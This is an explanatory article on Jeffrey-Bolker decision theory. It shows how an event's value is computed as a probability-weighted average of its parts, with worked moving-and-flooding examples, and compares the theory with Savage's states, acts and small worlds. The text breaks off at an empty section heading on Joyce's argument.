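# Jeffrey-Bolker decision theory: how the value of an event depends on its parts

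## What does it mean to value an event instead of a complete outcome?

Jeffrey-Bolker decision theory is a mathematical account of how a rational agent's beliefs, desires and preferences fit together. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set it out in the 1960s, and the mathematician Ethan Bolker supplied its axioms. Like other expected utility theories, it describes beliefs with probabilities and desires with numbers for how good things would be. The agent has a probability and a value for every proposition she considers possible, such as "I move to the coast" or "it rains tomorrow", even if it doesn't describe a final outcome. Most other expected utility theories start from the values of final outcomes, such as sums of money or states of health, and use them to work out the value of anything uncertain.

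Final outcomes are hard to find. In *Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) imagined a person who is about to go on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. Savage didn't count owning the bathing suit as an outcome, because its worth depends on whether the picnic is near water. His example of a real outcome was "a refreshing swim with friends". In *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, the philosopher John Broome (1990) applied the same reasoning to the swim. The swimmer may or may not get cramp, and how much she wants the swim depends on how likely she thinks cramp is. If she does get cramp, she may or may not drown. Each apparent outcome includes several possibilities, and its value depends partly on her beliefs about them.

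Savage himself saw that what looks like a sure outcome can depend on uncertain events. He described a man called Jones who must choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The convertible is worth having despite its fragility only if Jones gets his long holiday somewhere warm, and either car is a mistake if someone in his family falls ill and he needs the cash. Savage concluded that an outcome in the strict sense is "an idealization that can perhaps never be well approximated". His practical remedy was to treat a small part of life as if it were the whole, and to let uncertain things stand in for sure ones. Broome accepts that this often works for everyday decisions and doubts only that outcomes can be distinguished from uncertain prospects in principle. He allows that complete possible worlds, each one a full way for everything to be, might count as outcomes.

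### Propositions, probability and expected value

A proposition is anything that can be true or false. "Event" means the same thing here, and it covers the agent's own acts ("I take the bus") as well as the weather. We can picture a proposition as the set of possible worlds in which it is true. In Savage's example of a dozen eggs, each egg is either good or rotten, so there are 4,096 possible combinations. "Exactly one egg is rotten" is the set of 12 of those combinations, and "at least one egg is rotten" is the set of 4,095.

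When propositions are treated as sets of possible worlds, "and", "or" and "not" become operations on sets. "A and B" is the overlap of the two sets, "A or B" is everything in either, and "not A" is everything outside A. A Boolean algebra is a collection of propositions closed under these three operations. If an agent's algebra contains "I swim" and "I get cramp", it also contains "I swim and get cramp", "I swim or get cramp" and "I do not swim". Every such algebra contains a proposition true in all worlds (the tautology) and one true in none (the contradiction). The agent does not rank the contradiction, because there is no way for it to come true and so nothing to assess.

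The probability of A, P(A), measures how strongly the agent believes A, on a scale from 0 to 1. When two propositions exclude each other, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. The conditional probability of B given A is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true, and it equals P(A and B) / P(A). If a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that she will swim and a 2% chance that she will swim and get a cramp, her probability of getting a cramp given that she swims is 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%.

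A partition is a set of mutually exclusive propositions that together cover every case. "Traffic is heavy" and "traffic is light" form a partition, if one ignores anything in between. An expected value is an average over a partition, calculated by multiplying the value of each case by its probability and adding the results. Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) describes a traveller choosing between walking to an appointment and taking the bus. The bus is worth −2 in heavy traffic and 1 in light traffic, while walking is worth −1 either way. If heavy and light traffic are equally likely, the bus has an expected value of (0.5 × −2) + (0.5 × 1) = −0.5, so it is better than walking. Walking becomes better once the probability of heavy traffic exceeds two thirds.

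### Savage's three kinds of object and Jeffrey's one

Savage built his theory from states, acts and outcomes, which he called "consequences". A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An outcome is anything that may happen to the person. An act is a rule that assigns an outcome to each state. In his best-known illustration, a cook has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth, which may be rotten. The two states are that the sixth egg is good and that it is rotten. One act is to break it into the bowl, which gives a six-egg omelet if the egg is good and no omelet if it is rotten. Another is to break it into a saucer first, which gives a six-egg omelet if it is good and a five-egg omelet if it is rotten, with a saucer to wash in both cases. Each state has a probability and each outcome has a utility. The value of an act is its expected utility, which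 is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states in which they occur.

Bradley points out that for this to work, the description of the problem has to meet three conditions at once. The state and the act must together determine the outcome. An outcome must be equally good whichever state it occurs in and whichever act leads to it. And the probability of a state must not depend on the act. Bradley's example is someone deciding whether to buy health insurance, who describes the outcomes as levels of income. This may break the second condition, because a given income may be worth more to her when she is ill, since she has to pay for things she used to do herself, or less, since she enjoys money less. It may also break the third, because having insurance may make her careless about her health and so change the probability that she falls ill. She can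 meet the second condition by including in each outcome the help she can expect from friends, the public services available to her and her own state of mind. But the more detail an outcome contains, the more the states have to specify to determine it. Bradley thinks careful framing can usually satisfy any one of the conditions, but that satisfying all three together is very hard.

Jeffrey treats states, acts and outcomes as propositions in a single Boolean algebra. The agent has a probability for every proposition and a value for every proposition except the contradiction. Whether a proposition counts as a state or an outcome depends on the agent. In Bradley's example, rain is a state of the world for a farmer and an outcome for a shaman who dances to bring it. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, so she can have a probability for "I buy the insurance" as well as for "I fall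 ill", and the probability that she falls ill can depend on whether she buys the insurance. The value of an income can also differ between sickness and health, because "I earn this much and am ill" and "I earn this much and am well" are different propositions, each with its own value.

The swim is no longer a problem either, because "I swim with friends" has a value, which is the average of the values of swimming with cramp and swimming without it, weighted by how likely each is given that she swims. "I swim and get cramp" has the same sort of value and can be divided in turn. Bolker's axioms require that such division can always continue, a property called atomlessness, so no proposition in the algebra is a final outcome. Bradley prefers Jeffrey's framework because it demands less of how people describe their problems. He reports, though, that philosophers dispute whether its treatment of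 acts captures everything that matters in a decision, and in his own theory he extends the algebra to include Savage's kind of act.

### Value as the welcomeness of news

V(A), the value of A, measures how good the agent takes it to be that A is true, given her own beliefs about how A would come true. Jeffrey called this "desirability" and suggested thinking of it as the welcomeness of a piece of news. His book *The Logic of Decision* has a section called "Preference between News Items". On this reading, an agent prefers A to B when she finds the news that A is true more welcome than the news that B is true. She need not have any influence over either. In *Decision*, a later chapter on the theory, Jeffrey remarks that a person can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one while knowing that she cannot affect the weather. A proposition she is already certain of is not news to her, and its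 value is just the value of things as she expects them to go.

The value of a piece of news depends partly on what it makes likely about other matters, so rankings of news can look odd at first. In Jeffrey's example, a man would rather die than be dishonoured, and means to kill himself if dishonour comes, yet he would rather learn that he will be alive tomorrow than that he will not be dishonoured. Jeffrey supposes that the man gives probability 0.33 to each of three cases: death with dishonour, death without it, and life with his honour intact. The remaining 0.01 is for living on in dishonour, which he regards as dreadful. With the values Jeffrey chooses, death scores 0.5 and dishonour −2.9, but being alive tomorrow scores 6.8 and escaping dishonour only 5.5. The news that he will be alive makes it nearly certain that his honour is safe too, whereas the news that his honour is safe leaves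 an even chance that he will be dead.

Because of the same feature, an event can be bad news without being harmful. In the 1950s, the statistician R. A. Fisher urged people to take seriously the possibility that a single gene inclines its carriers both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. Jeffrey observes that if this were so, smoking would be bad news for smokers but not bad for their health, because it would only be a sign of the gene.

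Comparing V(A) to the value of news is accurate only if one leaves out any good or harm that comes from being told the news, because A and "the agent is told A" are different propositions. Suppose a woman's friends are planning a surprise party for her. She may value "my friends are planning a surprise party" highly and "someone tells me that my friends are planning a surprise party" much less, because being told spoils the surprise. V(A) is the value of the first proposition.

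### Where the theory came from

Jeffrey was born in Boston in 1926. He studied under two leading philosophers of science, Rudolf Carnap in Chicago and Carl Hempel in Princeton, and designed computers for several years in between. According to Joyce's biographical entry, *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he completed *The Logic of Decision* in 1963–64 at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, where the logician Kurt Gödel had invited him. The book was published in 1965. According to Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, Jeffrey wanted to handle cases in which the states depend on the acts, like the insurance buyer's health, without using any notion of cause. In the revised edition of 1983, he added a further test for choices, ratifiability, in response to critics who thought the theory could not do without causes.

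Bolker reached the same theory from physics. A statement about a classical physical system picks out a set of the system's possible conditions, and such sets form a Boolean algebra. In quantum mechanics, the corresponding objects are subspaces of a Hilbert space. They form a lattice, which has its own counterparts of "and" and "or" that do not obey all the Boolean laws. The expected value of a measured quantity still behaves as an average there. Bolker's aim in the 1960s was to prove theorems in this unfamiliar logic, according to notes for his talk (Bolker 1998, in *The Logic of Decision Symposium in honor of Richard Jeffrey*).

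Bolker's published results concern the ordinary Boolean case. *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (Bolker 1966) treated the problem as pure mathematics. A measure assigns sizes to sets so that the sizes of separate parts add up, and value in Jeffrey's theory has the form of one measure divided by another. *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker 1967) applied this mathematics to Jeffrey's model and gave a theorem that derives probabilities and values from preferences. The quantum version remained unfinished, and in 1998 Bolker was still asking his audience whether such a logic of decision exists.

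### A framework and a rule for choosing

The theory described so far does not include a rule for choosing an act. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post, criticizes the use of "decision theory" for both a framework that represents an agent's beliefs and desires and a rule that picks out an act. Bradley makes a similar distinction between two principles. The first is a consistency requirement that an agent should prefer A to B exactly when she expects more benefit given A than given B. The second is that she should choose the option she most prefers. An agent can satisfy the first principle even in her preferences about the weather, which she can't choose.

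Jeffrey originally combined the framework with the rule that an agent should make true whichever available proposition has the highest value. Philosophers call this evidential decision theory. Causal decision theorists reject the rule because of Newcomb problems, in which an act is a sign of something good that it does nothing to bring about. Some of them still use Jeffrey's single algebra of propositions but calculate the merit of an act differently.

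Broome thinks these cases may well count against Jeffrey's theory as a theory of decision, but that they don't count against it as a theory of valuation. If an act is a reliable sign of good things, someone who learns she is going to perform it has reason to be pleased, whether or not she ought to choose it. He adds that valuation must ultimately bear on decisions, but that the connection can be indirect. Before a government decides anything, it may need to calculate at length how good or bad each alternative would be for its people, and in those calculations "good" need not mean "what a person should choose".

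## How is an event's value worked out from its parts?

In Jeffrey's theory, a single rule connects the value of an event with the values of its parts. For any two propositions A and B that exclude each other,

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)].

Under the value formula, the value of "A or B" is the average of the values of A and B, weighted by their probabilities. The agent has to start with some values, from which the formula determines others.

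Multiplying both sides by P(A) + P(B), which is the probability of "A or B", gives a version that is easier to calculate with:

P(A or B)V(A or B) = P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B).

If we multiply each event's probability by its value, the products add up over mutually exclusive parts just as probabilities do. Bradley (2006), in *A Unified Bayesian Decision Theory*, states the formula in this form, and Broome calls the product of probability and value "a convenient construction". We find an event's value by adding up the products for its parts and dividing by the sum of their probabilities.

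### A worked example

Suppose a woman doesn't know whether she will move to the coast, or whether her home, wherever it is, will flood in the next few years. Let M be "I move to the coast" and F be "my home floods". She has a probability and a value for each of the four combinations of M and F being true or false.

| Case | Probability | Value | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and F | 0.1 | −20 | −2 |
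| M and not-F | 0.4 | 10 | 4 |
| not-M and F | 0.1 | −10 | −1 |
| not-M and not-F | 0.4 | −2.5 | −1 |

M is true in the top two rows, so its value is the sum of their products divided by the sum of their probabilities. The same method gives the value of each of the other events:

- V(M) = (−2 + 4) / (0.1 + 0.4) = 4
- V(not-M) = (−1 − 1) / (0.1 + 0.4) = −4
- V(F) = (−2 − 1) / (0.1 + 0.1) = −15
- V(not-F) = (4 − 1) / (0.4 + 0.4) = 3.75

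She would welcome the news that she is going to move because she thinks a flood at the coast is unlikely, even though it is the worst of the four cases. The proposition that covers all four rows is certain to be true. Its products sum to 0 and its probabilities sum to 1, so its value is 0.

### Why the weights are conditional probabilities

Someone thinking about a move would probably not start from the probability of "I move and my home floods". She would ask how likely a flood is if she moves, and how bad it would be. The value formula covers this way of thinking too. There are two ways for M to be true, "M and F" and "M and not-F", and they exclude each other. So

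V(M) = [P(M and F)V(M and F) + P(M and not-F)V(M and not-F)] / P(M).

P(M and F) / P(M) is the conditional probability of a flood given that she moves, P(F|M). In the example it is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The equation therefore becomes

V(M) = P(F|M)V(M and F) + P(not-F|M)V(M and not-F) = (0.2 × −20) + (0.8 × 10) = 4.

The same reasoning works for a partition with any number of cases, because the products go on adding up as we join more exclusive parts. If B1, B2, ..., Bn form a partition, then

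V(A) = P(B1|A)V(A and B1) + P(B2|A)V(A and B2) + ... + P(Bn|A)V(A and Bn),

where we leave out any case that cannot be true together with A. Suppose the woman distinguishes minor floods from major ones. Given that she moves, she thinks there is an 80% chance of no flood, a 15% chance of a minor one and a 5% chance of a major one, and she values these cases at 10, −10 and −50. Then V(M) = 8 − 1.5 − 2.5 = 4, as before. (The choice of partition never affects the answer, as the next section proves.)

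In *Supposition and desire in a non-classical setting*, Williams (2010) calls this the central equation of Jeffrey's decision theory. Williams notes that the philosopher David Lewis accepted it as a constraint on belief and desire but rejected Jeffrey's rule for choosing acts.

Broome explains that dividing by P(A) makes the value of A the value the agent expects, supposing that A is true. Without the division, the calculation for M would give −2 + 4 = 2, and the answer would depend on how likely she was to move. If her probability of moving fell from 0.5 to 0.05 while the risk of flooding at the coast stayed the same, the sum would fall to 0.2, even though nothing about life at the coast had changed.

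The weight given to a flood should be its probability if she moves, not its overall probability, P(F). In the example the two are equal, because she thinks a flood has a probability of 0.2 whether she moves or not. Suppose instead that she puts the risk at 0.3 if she moves and 0.1 if she stays. Since moving and staying are equally likely, the overall risk is still 0.2, and a calculation based on it would still put V(M) at 4. The correct calculation uses 0.3, the risk she would face by moving, and gives (0.3 × −20) + (0.7 × 10) = 1.

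The parts, such as the swim with cramp, can themselves be divided, so their values are also averages. An agent calculating an event's value can stop dividing at whatever level she has values for.

The formula for V(A) divides by P(A), so it requires P(A) to be greater than zero. Bolker's axioms go further and exclude every proposition with probability zero except the contradiction. Broome explains that if the agent prefers A to B but B has probability zero, then "A or B" has exactly the value of A, whereas Bolker's averaging axiom requires it to rank strictly between A and B. Bolker's answer was that a person can leave such propositions out of her algebra. Broome thinks this may be acceptable for one person. But when several people's preferences cover the same propositions, it amounts to assuming that they all give zero probability to the same ones.

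### What a value of zero means

The certain proposition has a value of 0 in the example because the four starting values average to 0 when weighted by probability. Setting its value to 0 is a convention of Jeffrey's, which Broome calls a "convenient normalization". Bradley makes this convention an axiom, to match the axiom that the certain proposition has probability 1, but notes that Jeffrey usually treats it as a choice of scale.

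The value formula doesn't require the convention. If the woman added 100 to all her values, every average would rise by 100, because the weights in an average sum to 1. V(M) would be 104, V(not-M) would be 96, and moving would still be better by 8. If an agent's value for the certain proposition isn't 0, she can make it 0 by subtracting it from all her values. In Jeffrey's example of death and dishonour, the certain proposition has a value of 2.63, so subtracting 2.63 from every value puts the example on the conventional scale.

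With the zero in this place, a positive value means that an event would be good news compared with how the agent expects things to go, and a negative value means that it would be bad news. The woman's −2.5 for staying put and escaping a flood means that this case is a little worse than her average expectation, which includes an even chance of moving. She wouldn't necessarily be unhappy, because a contented person and a miserable one could have the same numbers. Wolfgang Schwarz compares the choice of zero to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and in *A note on the scaling of desirability* he warns against drawing substantive conclusions from it. The zero can also move when the agent learns something, as a later section explains.

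### "Not" and overlapping "or"

The convention gives a short formula for the value of a proposition's denial. A and not-A exclude each other and cover every case, so their products must sum to the value of the certain proposition:

P(A)V(A) + P(not-A)V(not-A) = 0.

Rearranging gives

V(not-A) = −V(A)P(A) / P(not-A).

For the flood, V(not-F) = 15 × 0.2 / 0.8 = 3.75. News of a flood would be terrible, but news of no flood would be only mildly good, because she mostly expects that already. If an event has a probability of 0.99 and a value of 1, its denial has a value of −99.

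Denying two propositions need not reverse their order of preference, because the formula depends on probability as well as value. The woman prefers moving (4) to escaping a flood (3.75), but she also prefers not moving (−4) to a flood (−15). Jeffrey uses death and dishonour to show that assuming a reversal is a fallacy. On the conventional scale, death is worth −2.13 and dishonour −5.57, so death is the better news. Death has a probability of 0.66 and dishonour 0.34, so the formula gives 4.13 for being alive and 2.87 for escaping dishonour, which makes being alive the better news as well.

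The value formula applies directly only when A and B exclude each other. M and F do not, since she might move and be flooded. Adding the products for M and F would count that case twice, so we subtract it once, and do the same with the probabilities:

V(A or B) = [P(A)V(A) + P(B)V(B) − P(A and B)V(A and B)] / [P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B)].

For "I move or my home floods", this gives (2 − 3 + 2) / (0.5 + 0.2 − 0.1) = 1 / 0.6, or about 1.67. Without subtracting the overlap, the result would be −1 / 0.7, or about −1.43, which would wrongly count the event as bad news.

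### Between the best part and the worst

An event's value is a weighted average of the values of its parts, so it lies between the values of the best and worst parts, or equals them if all the parts have the same value. Jeffrey proves this for two exclusive propositions, A and B. If w is the probability of A given "A or B", then the value of "A or B" is w times V(A) plus (1 − w) times V(B), which can't fall outside the range from V(A) to V(B). Bradley's intuitive reason is that the agent may not know in which way a prospect will come true, but at worst it will be the way she likes least, and at best the way she likes most.

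The agent can use this to check her values even when she has no idea of the probabilities. If moving is worth −20 with a flood and 10 without one, she can't coherently value moving at 12, whatever the risk of flooding. A rough idea of the risk narrows the range of coherent values. If she thinks the risk is between 10% and 30%, moving must be worth between 1 and 7.

The check works only if the parts exclude each other. Moving is worth 4 and escaping a flood is worth 3.75, but "I move or my home does not flood" is worth only (2 + 3 − 4) / (0.5 + 0.8 − 0.4), or about 1.11, less than either. Both propositions have high values because they include the same good case, moving without a flood. The combined proposition counts that case only once but includes the worse cases from both.

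### Solving for a missing part

The value formula can also run backwards. Suppose the woman is confident that moving is worth 4 and that moving without a flood is worth 10, and she puts the risk of a flood at the coast at 0.2, but she finds it hard to say how bad a flood there would be. Her other numbers settle it:

V(M and F) = [V(M) − P(not-F|M)V(M and not-F)] / P(F|M) = (4 − 8) / 0.2 = −20.

The answer is very sensitive to mistakes in the inputs. If moving is really worth 5, the calculation gives −15, and if it is worth 3, the calculation gives −25. The formula divides by 0.2, so an error of 1 in V(M) becomes an error of 5. An error of 1 in the value of moving without a flood becomes an error of 4. If the risk is 0.25 instead of 0.2, the value of a flood at the coast comes out at −14.

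The problem gets worse as the missing part gets less likely. If the risk of a flood were 0.02, an error of 1 in V(M) would become an error of 50. Working forwards from the parts to the whole shrinks errors instead. With a flood risk of 0.2, an error of 1 in the value of a flood at the coast changes V(M) by only 0.2. So solving for a missing part works best when that part makes up a large share of the whole's probability. For a rare disaster, it is safer to judge its value directly and calculate the value of the whole from that.

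### Finding conflicts

When an agent has stated more numbers than she needs, the value formula can show that they are inconsistent. Suppose the woman values moving at 4, moving with a flood at −20, and moving without one at 10, but puts the risk of a flood at the coast at 0.4. By the formula, moving is worth (0.4 × −20) + (0.6 × 10) = −2, not the 4 she stated.

She could resolve the conflict by changing any one of the four numbers:

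- lowering the value of moving from 4 to −2
- lowering the risk of a flood from 0.4 to 0.2
- raising the value of moving with a flood from −20 to −5
- raising the value of moving without a flood from 10 to 20

She could also change several of them by smaller amounts. The formula gives no reason to prefer one change to another. The choice depends on how good her grounds are for each judgment, for example whether she looked up the flood risk or guessed it.

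Correcting one value may require changing others. If she lowers the value of moving to −2, still values staying at −4, and considers the two equally likely, the certain proposition has a value of −3. To restore the convention that its value is 0, she adds 3 to every value, which puts moving at 1 and staying at −1. She still prefers to move, but the difference between the two values has shrunk from 8 to 2.

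Jeffrey calls a set of judgments consistent if at least one assignment of probabilities and utilities to possible worlds makes them all true. By this definition, the woman's four judgments are inconsistent, but any three of them are consistent. Jeffrey (1999) later describes the probability calculus as a logic that helps people notice inconsistencies but "does not tell us how to make up our minds".

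The woman could try to escape the conflict by saying that the move she valued at 4 was not quite the same proposition as the move she later divided into cases. Broome has argued that consistency can't constrain anyone's attitudes unless rationality limits which distinctions can justify a difference in attitude. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face*, Bradley agrees that something must limit these distinctions, but thinks a person's own values can do it. If the woman doesn't care about the difference between the two moves, she has no reason to value them differently, and the conflict remains.

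### Coherent numbers and bad beliefs

Coherent numbers can still be badly wrong. Suppose the woman's estimate of a 20% flood risk comes from an old map, and a current one would show 60%. With the better estimate and the same values for the parts, moving would be worth (0.6 × −20) + (0.4 × 10) = −8. In Bradley's example, a person mistakes vinegar for wine and drinks it. The choice makes sense given his belief, but it turns out badly because the belief is false.

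Bradley therefore separates two demands that people often confuse when they call someone irrational. The first is that a person's beliefs and preferences should be consistent with each other and with the evidence she recognises. The second is that she should take account of all the available evidence and give proper weight to the consequences of her actions. He counts only the first as a requirement of rationality. In his view, someone who sets out for a train without knowing that the trains have stopped is not irrational, though she would be if she knew and went anyway.

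Bradley takes the same view of strange desires. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought such preferences irrational, because the day of the week is no reason to mind a pain less. Bradley replies that the man is inconsistent only if he himself accepts that a pain on Tuesday matters as much as the same pain on Wednesday. The value formula can't settle the disagreement, because "I am in pain on Tuesday" and "I am in pain on Wednesday" are different propositions. The man can give them any values he likes as long as the value of "I am in pain on Tuesday or Wednesday" is consistent with them.

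## Does it matter how an event is divided?

The woman in the last section worked out the value of moving by asking whether her home would flood. She could instead have asked whether she would find work near the coast or like her neighbours. In Jeffrey's theory, all these calculations give the same value for moving, as long as her probabilities and values are coherent. Philosophers call this property partition invariance.

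### Why the answer stays the same

Start with any partition B1, B2, ..., Bn. By the value formula, the products of probability and value add up over the different ways for A to be true:

P(A)V(A) = P(A and B1)V(A and B1) + ... + P(A and Bn)V(A and Bn).

Now divide B1 into two exclusive parts, C1 and C2. "A and B1" can be true in two ways, "A and C1" and "A and C2", so the value formula applies again:

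P(A and B1)V(A and B1) = P(A and C1)V(A and C1) + P(A and C2)V(A and C2).

The two new terms add up to the term they replace, so the total doesn't change. We can split every other cell in the same way, into as many parts as we like. Dividing the total by P(A) gives V(A), so V(A) is the same for the coarse partition and the fine one.

Sometimes neither of two partitions refines the other, as with "flood or no flood" and "work or no work". We can combine them into a third partition with cells such as "flood and work". This partition refines both originals, so each gives the same answer as the combined partition, and they therefore agree with each other. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, also states the property for partitions with infinitely many cells, provided that the cells can be listed one after another.

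In the earlier example, "I move and my home does not flood" had a probability of 0.4 and a value of 10. Suppose the woman divides this event by whether she finds work nearby. The part where she finds work has a probability of 0.1 and a value of 25, and the part where she doesn't has a probability of 0.3 and a value of 5. Multiplying each probability by its value gives 2.5 and 1.5, which add up to the 4 that the undivided event contributed. Moving with a flood still contributes −2, so V(M) = (−2 + 2.5 + 1.5) / 0.5 = 4, as before.

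She could also divide moving only by whether she has work. Suppose a flood at the coast would be worth −20 whether or not she had work, and she has a one in four chance of work whether or not there is a flood. Moving with work then has a probability of 0.125 and a value of (2.5 − 0.5) / 0.125 = 16. Moving without work has a probability of 0.375 and a value of (1.5 − 1.5) / 0.375 = 0. Given that she moves, these cases have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, so moving is again worth (0.25 × 16) + (0.75 × 0) = 4.

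The proof assumes that the woman's algebra already contains the distinction she draws. Thinking of a possibility for the first time can change her values, as a later section explains.

### A rule that depends on the choice of states

Savage's rule weights an act's outcome in each state by the unconditional probability of that state, not by the state's probability given the act. In the notation used here, the value of an act A under this rule is the sum of P(S)V(A and S) over all states S.

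If the states are "my home floods" and "my home does not flood", moving has a value of 4 and staying has a value of −4 under both sets of weights, because the risk of a flood is the same whether I move or stay.

Now let D be "I move exactly if my home floods". D is true if she moves and is flooded, and also if she stays and escapes a flood, so P(D) = 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5. D and not-D form a partition too. With unconditional weights, the calculation is:

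- moving: (0.5 × −20) + (0.5 × 10) = −5
- staying: (0.5 × −2.5) + (0.5 × −10) = −6.25

The conditional weights are different for each act. If she moves, D is true only if there is a flood, so P(D|M) = 0.2. If she stays, D is true only if there isn't one, so P(D|not-M) = 0.8. The calculation becomes:

- moving: (0.2 × −20) + (0.8 × 10) = 4
- staying: (0.8 × −2.5) + (0.2 × −10) = −4

Moving still comes out ahead with both sets of weights, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. If a flood at her present home were worth −6 instead of −10, the unconditional weights would give −4.25 for staying and −5 for moving, so staying would come out ahead. The conditional weights would still put moving ahead, with 4 for moving and −3.2 for staying.

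A Savage-style theorist would reply that D is not an admissible state, because states must not depend on the act. If there is going to be a flood, the agent makes D true by moving and false by staying. On this view, the bad result comes from misusing the rule.

That is a fair answer to the example, but the agent must then check her states before she can trust the calculation. The answer also leaves open which kind of independence she should check for. In the textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Schwarz distinguishes logical, probabilistic and causal independence. Two propositions are logically independent if they can be true or false in any combination. This requirement is too weak, since a student can study or not, and pass or not, in any combination, even though studying makes passing more likely. Probabilistic independence requires that P(S|A) = P(S) for every state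 S and act A, so the unconditional rule always gives the same answer as Jeffrey's. Requiring causal independence leads to causal decision theory, which a later section compares with Jeffrey's rule for choosing.

### The student who decides not to study

Badly chosen states can make a poor choice look like an obvious one. Schwarz's student is deciding whether to study for an exam, and she takes passing and failing as her states. He gives her these values:

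| | Passes | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Studies | 1 | −8 |
| Does not study | 5 | −2 |

Not studying is better in each column because she has more fun. One act dominates another when it is better in every state, and it seems obvious that nobody should choose a dominated act, so she concludes that she shouldn't study. She reaches the same conclusion if she uses unconditional weights, because the value of not studying is then higher by at least 4, whatever probability she gives to passing.

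Her mistake is to ignore that studying affects her chance of passing. Schwarz supposes that this chance is 90% if she studies and 20% if she doesn't. With these weights, studying is worth (0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × −8) = 0.1 and not studying is worth (0.2 × 5) + (0.8 × −2) = −0.6, so she should study.

She can also keep the unconditional rule and choose better states. If studying never turns a pass into a fail, there are three cases: she passes either way (probability 0.2), passes only if she studies (0.7), or fails either way (0.1). Studying is then worth 0.2 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.1, and not studying is worth 1 − 1.4 − 0.2 = −0.6, as before. The dominance argument no longer applies, because in the second case studying is worth 1 and not studying is worth −2.

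To set up these states, though, the student has to think about how her result depends on her work, which she left out the first time. With conditional weights, she can keep the simple division into passing and failing and put that information into the probabilities.

### Savage's small worlds

Savage had a further difficulty with dividing up the world, even when the states don't depend on the act. Strictly speaking, his theory is about a single grand decision: a person's choice, once and for all, of how to live. He thought this idealization unrealistic, and said his theory could be realistic only if some everyday decisions were miniature versions of the grand one.

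Savage called the simplified model of an everyday decision a small world. Each of its states combines many states of the grand world, and each of its outcomes is an act in the grand world, with uncertain results. His example is a lottery in which a person may drive away a car, lead away a goat, face a firing squad or be left as he was. In the small world, all four results count as final outcomes.

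Savage asked whether a small world that satisfies all his axioms must have the same probabilities and utilities as the grand world. To his surprise, the utilities always match, but the probabilities may not.

For example, suppose a man can win a bathing suit and thinks a hot summer and a cool one are equally likely. The suit would be worth 3 to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one, so it is worth 2 on average. Winning nothing is worth 0. A ticket that wins him the suit only if the summer is hot is therefore worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, and one that wins it only if the summer is cool is worth 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

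An observer who models the man's decision in Savage's way, with "suit" and "nothing" as the only outcomes, has to treat the suit as equally good in both kinds of summer. The man values the first ticket three times as much as the second, so the observer concludes that the man gives a hot summer a probability of 0.75. Using the suit's average value of 2, the observer also gets the right values for both tickets, since 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 and 0.25 × 2 = 0.5. The mistake would show up only if the observer used the 0.75 elsewhere, for example to predict how the man would bet money on the weather.

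Savage's own example has infinitely many states, as his axioms require. The grand-world states are the points of a square, all equally likely, and each small-world state specifies only a point's horizontal position. The prizes are multiples of a single good whose value varies from point to point. As a result, the small-world probabilities are too high for the parts of the square where the good is worth more.

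Savage called a small world a pseudo-microcosm if it satisfies the axioms, and a microcosm if its probabilities are also right. To be a microcosm, a small world must have outcomes whose differences in value are the same whichever of its states is true. The bathing suit fails this condition because it is worth 3 more than nothing in a hot summer but 1 more in a cool one. Savage admitted he saw no way to check the condition "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Two outcomes with fixed values in the grand world would be enough, but after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla he conceded that even the idea of such an outcome requires taking the grand world seriously.

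He thought the risk of being misled in practice was remote, but called the lack of a usable test "ground for caution". He was most confident about lotteries with numbered tickets. The number on a ticket ordinarily doesn't affect how much a person would enjoy a car, so the prize has the same value whichever number comes up.

In Jeffrey's theory, the suit can have different values in hot and cool summers, just as an income can in sickness and in health. The man can use a coarse model in which the suit is worth 2, or a finer one in which it is worth 3 or 1 depending on the summer. A hot summer has a probability of 0.5 in both models. A later section discusses whether an observer could discover that probability from the man's preferences alone.

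### What later authors made of small worlds

An obvious response to Savage's problem is to describe outcomes in more detail, so that "suit in a hot summer" and "suit in a cool summer" count as different, but this causes trouble elsewhere in his theory. Savage's proof requires a constant act for every outcome, meaning an act that produces that outcome in every state. *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) gives the example of a traveller arriving in a nearby city by plane at a certain time. The theory requires an act that gets her there by plane even if the airline cancels the flight, which is impossible. More detailed outcomes make such cases more common. Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts of unequal value are enough if each act has only finitely many possible outcomes. This removes the need for most of the impossible acts, but each outcome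 must still be equally good in every state.

In *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models*, Modica (1991) rejects the idea that everyday decisions are copies of a grand one, and proposes to study them as they are. The agent suspects that her list of states has left something out. If she ranks an outcome highly, she prefers it to an act that would produce it in every state on her list, because something she hasn't thought of might prevent it. If the outcome is bad, she prefers the act for the same reason. The smaller the difference in value she sees between the outcome and the act, the more she trusts her model.

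Other authors have used Savage's distinction between small and large worlds to limit where his theory applies. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory outside a small world, and complains that modern Bayesians apply it everywhere. In *Making decisions in large worlds*, Binmore explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage quoted. A person can always look before she leaps in a small world, but in a large world there are some bridges she can't cross until she comes to them. Huttegger makes a similar distinction in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), where a small world is a situation whose structure the learner fully knows.

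Partition invariance deals with the kind of error in the bathing suit example. The man knew that summers could be hot or cool, but his small world went wrong because it ignored that difference, which he cared about. Partition invariance can't help someone who hasn't thought of a possibility, because the proof applies only to distinctions already in the agent's algebra.

### Joyce's argument for partition invariance

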